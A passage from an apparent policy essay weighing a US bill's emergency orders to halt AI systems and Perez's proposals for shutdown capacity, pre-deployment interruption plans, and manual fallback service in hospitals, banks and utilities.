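Defenders of the bill can point out that any order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a deleted test could not justify closing a model to the public. They might also argue that waiting for perfect definitions is risky, because Congress might pass something broader with less thought after another serious incident. Klaassen and Frazier themselves cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Adding a minimum level of harm to the three definitions that lack one would take a few lines and remove much of the uncertainty, although a minimum set too high would prevent officials from acting on an early warning.

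### Perez's two layers

Perez wants a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where it can be halted, and emergency powers that cover the infrastructure. He criticises H.R. 9917 because its orders would go only to the company operating the technology, would come after an incident, and would have no time limit or conditions for restarting. He also wants the parties to a deployment to agree a binding interruption plan before the system goes into use.

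That last requirement fits new systems much better than old ones. A hospital that bought its software in 2025 can no longer write a plan before deployment, and its vendor, cloud supplier and network provider may have no reason to reopen their contracts. A lawmaker could set a deadline for existing systems to have a plan and let the hospital record which suppliers refused to take part. Some plans would be incomplete, but the hospital would at least know which shutdowns it could carry out alone.

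The second layer of Perez's proposal is easier to apply to systems already in use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to give the people they serve a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, and the supervising authority would need its own plan for working without the systems it may order stopped. Perez points out that American continuity rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery but do not require an institution to be able to work without AI.

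The main objection is that staff must spend time practising a manual procedure they may never use. This would be hardest for small hospitals with few spare nurses. But many hospitals already rehearse for power cuts and computer failures, and could add an AI interruption to these drills. The duty would also apply to the hospital however old its software is, so the vendor could not avoid it by leaving the design unchanged.
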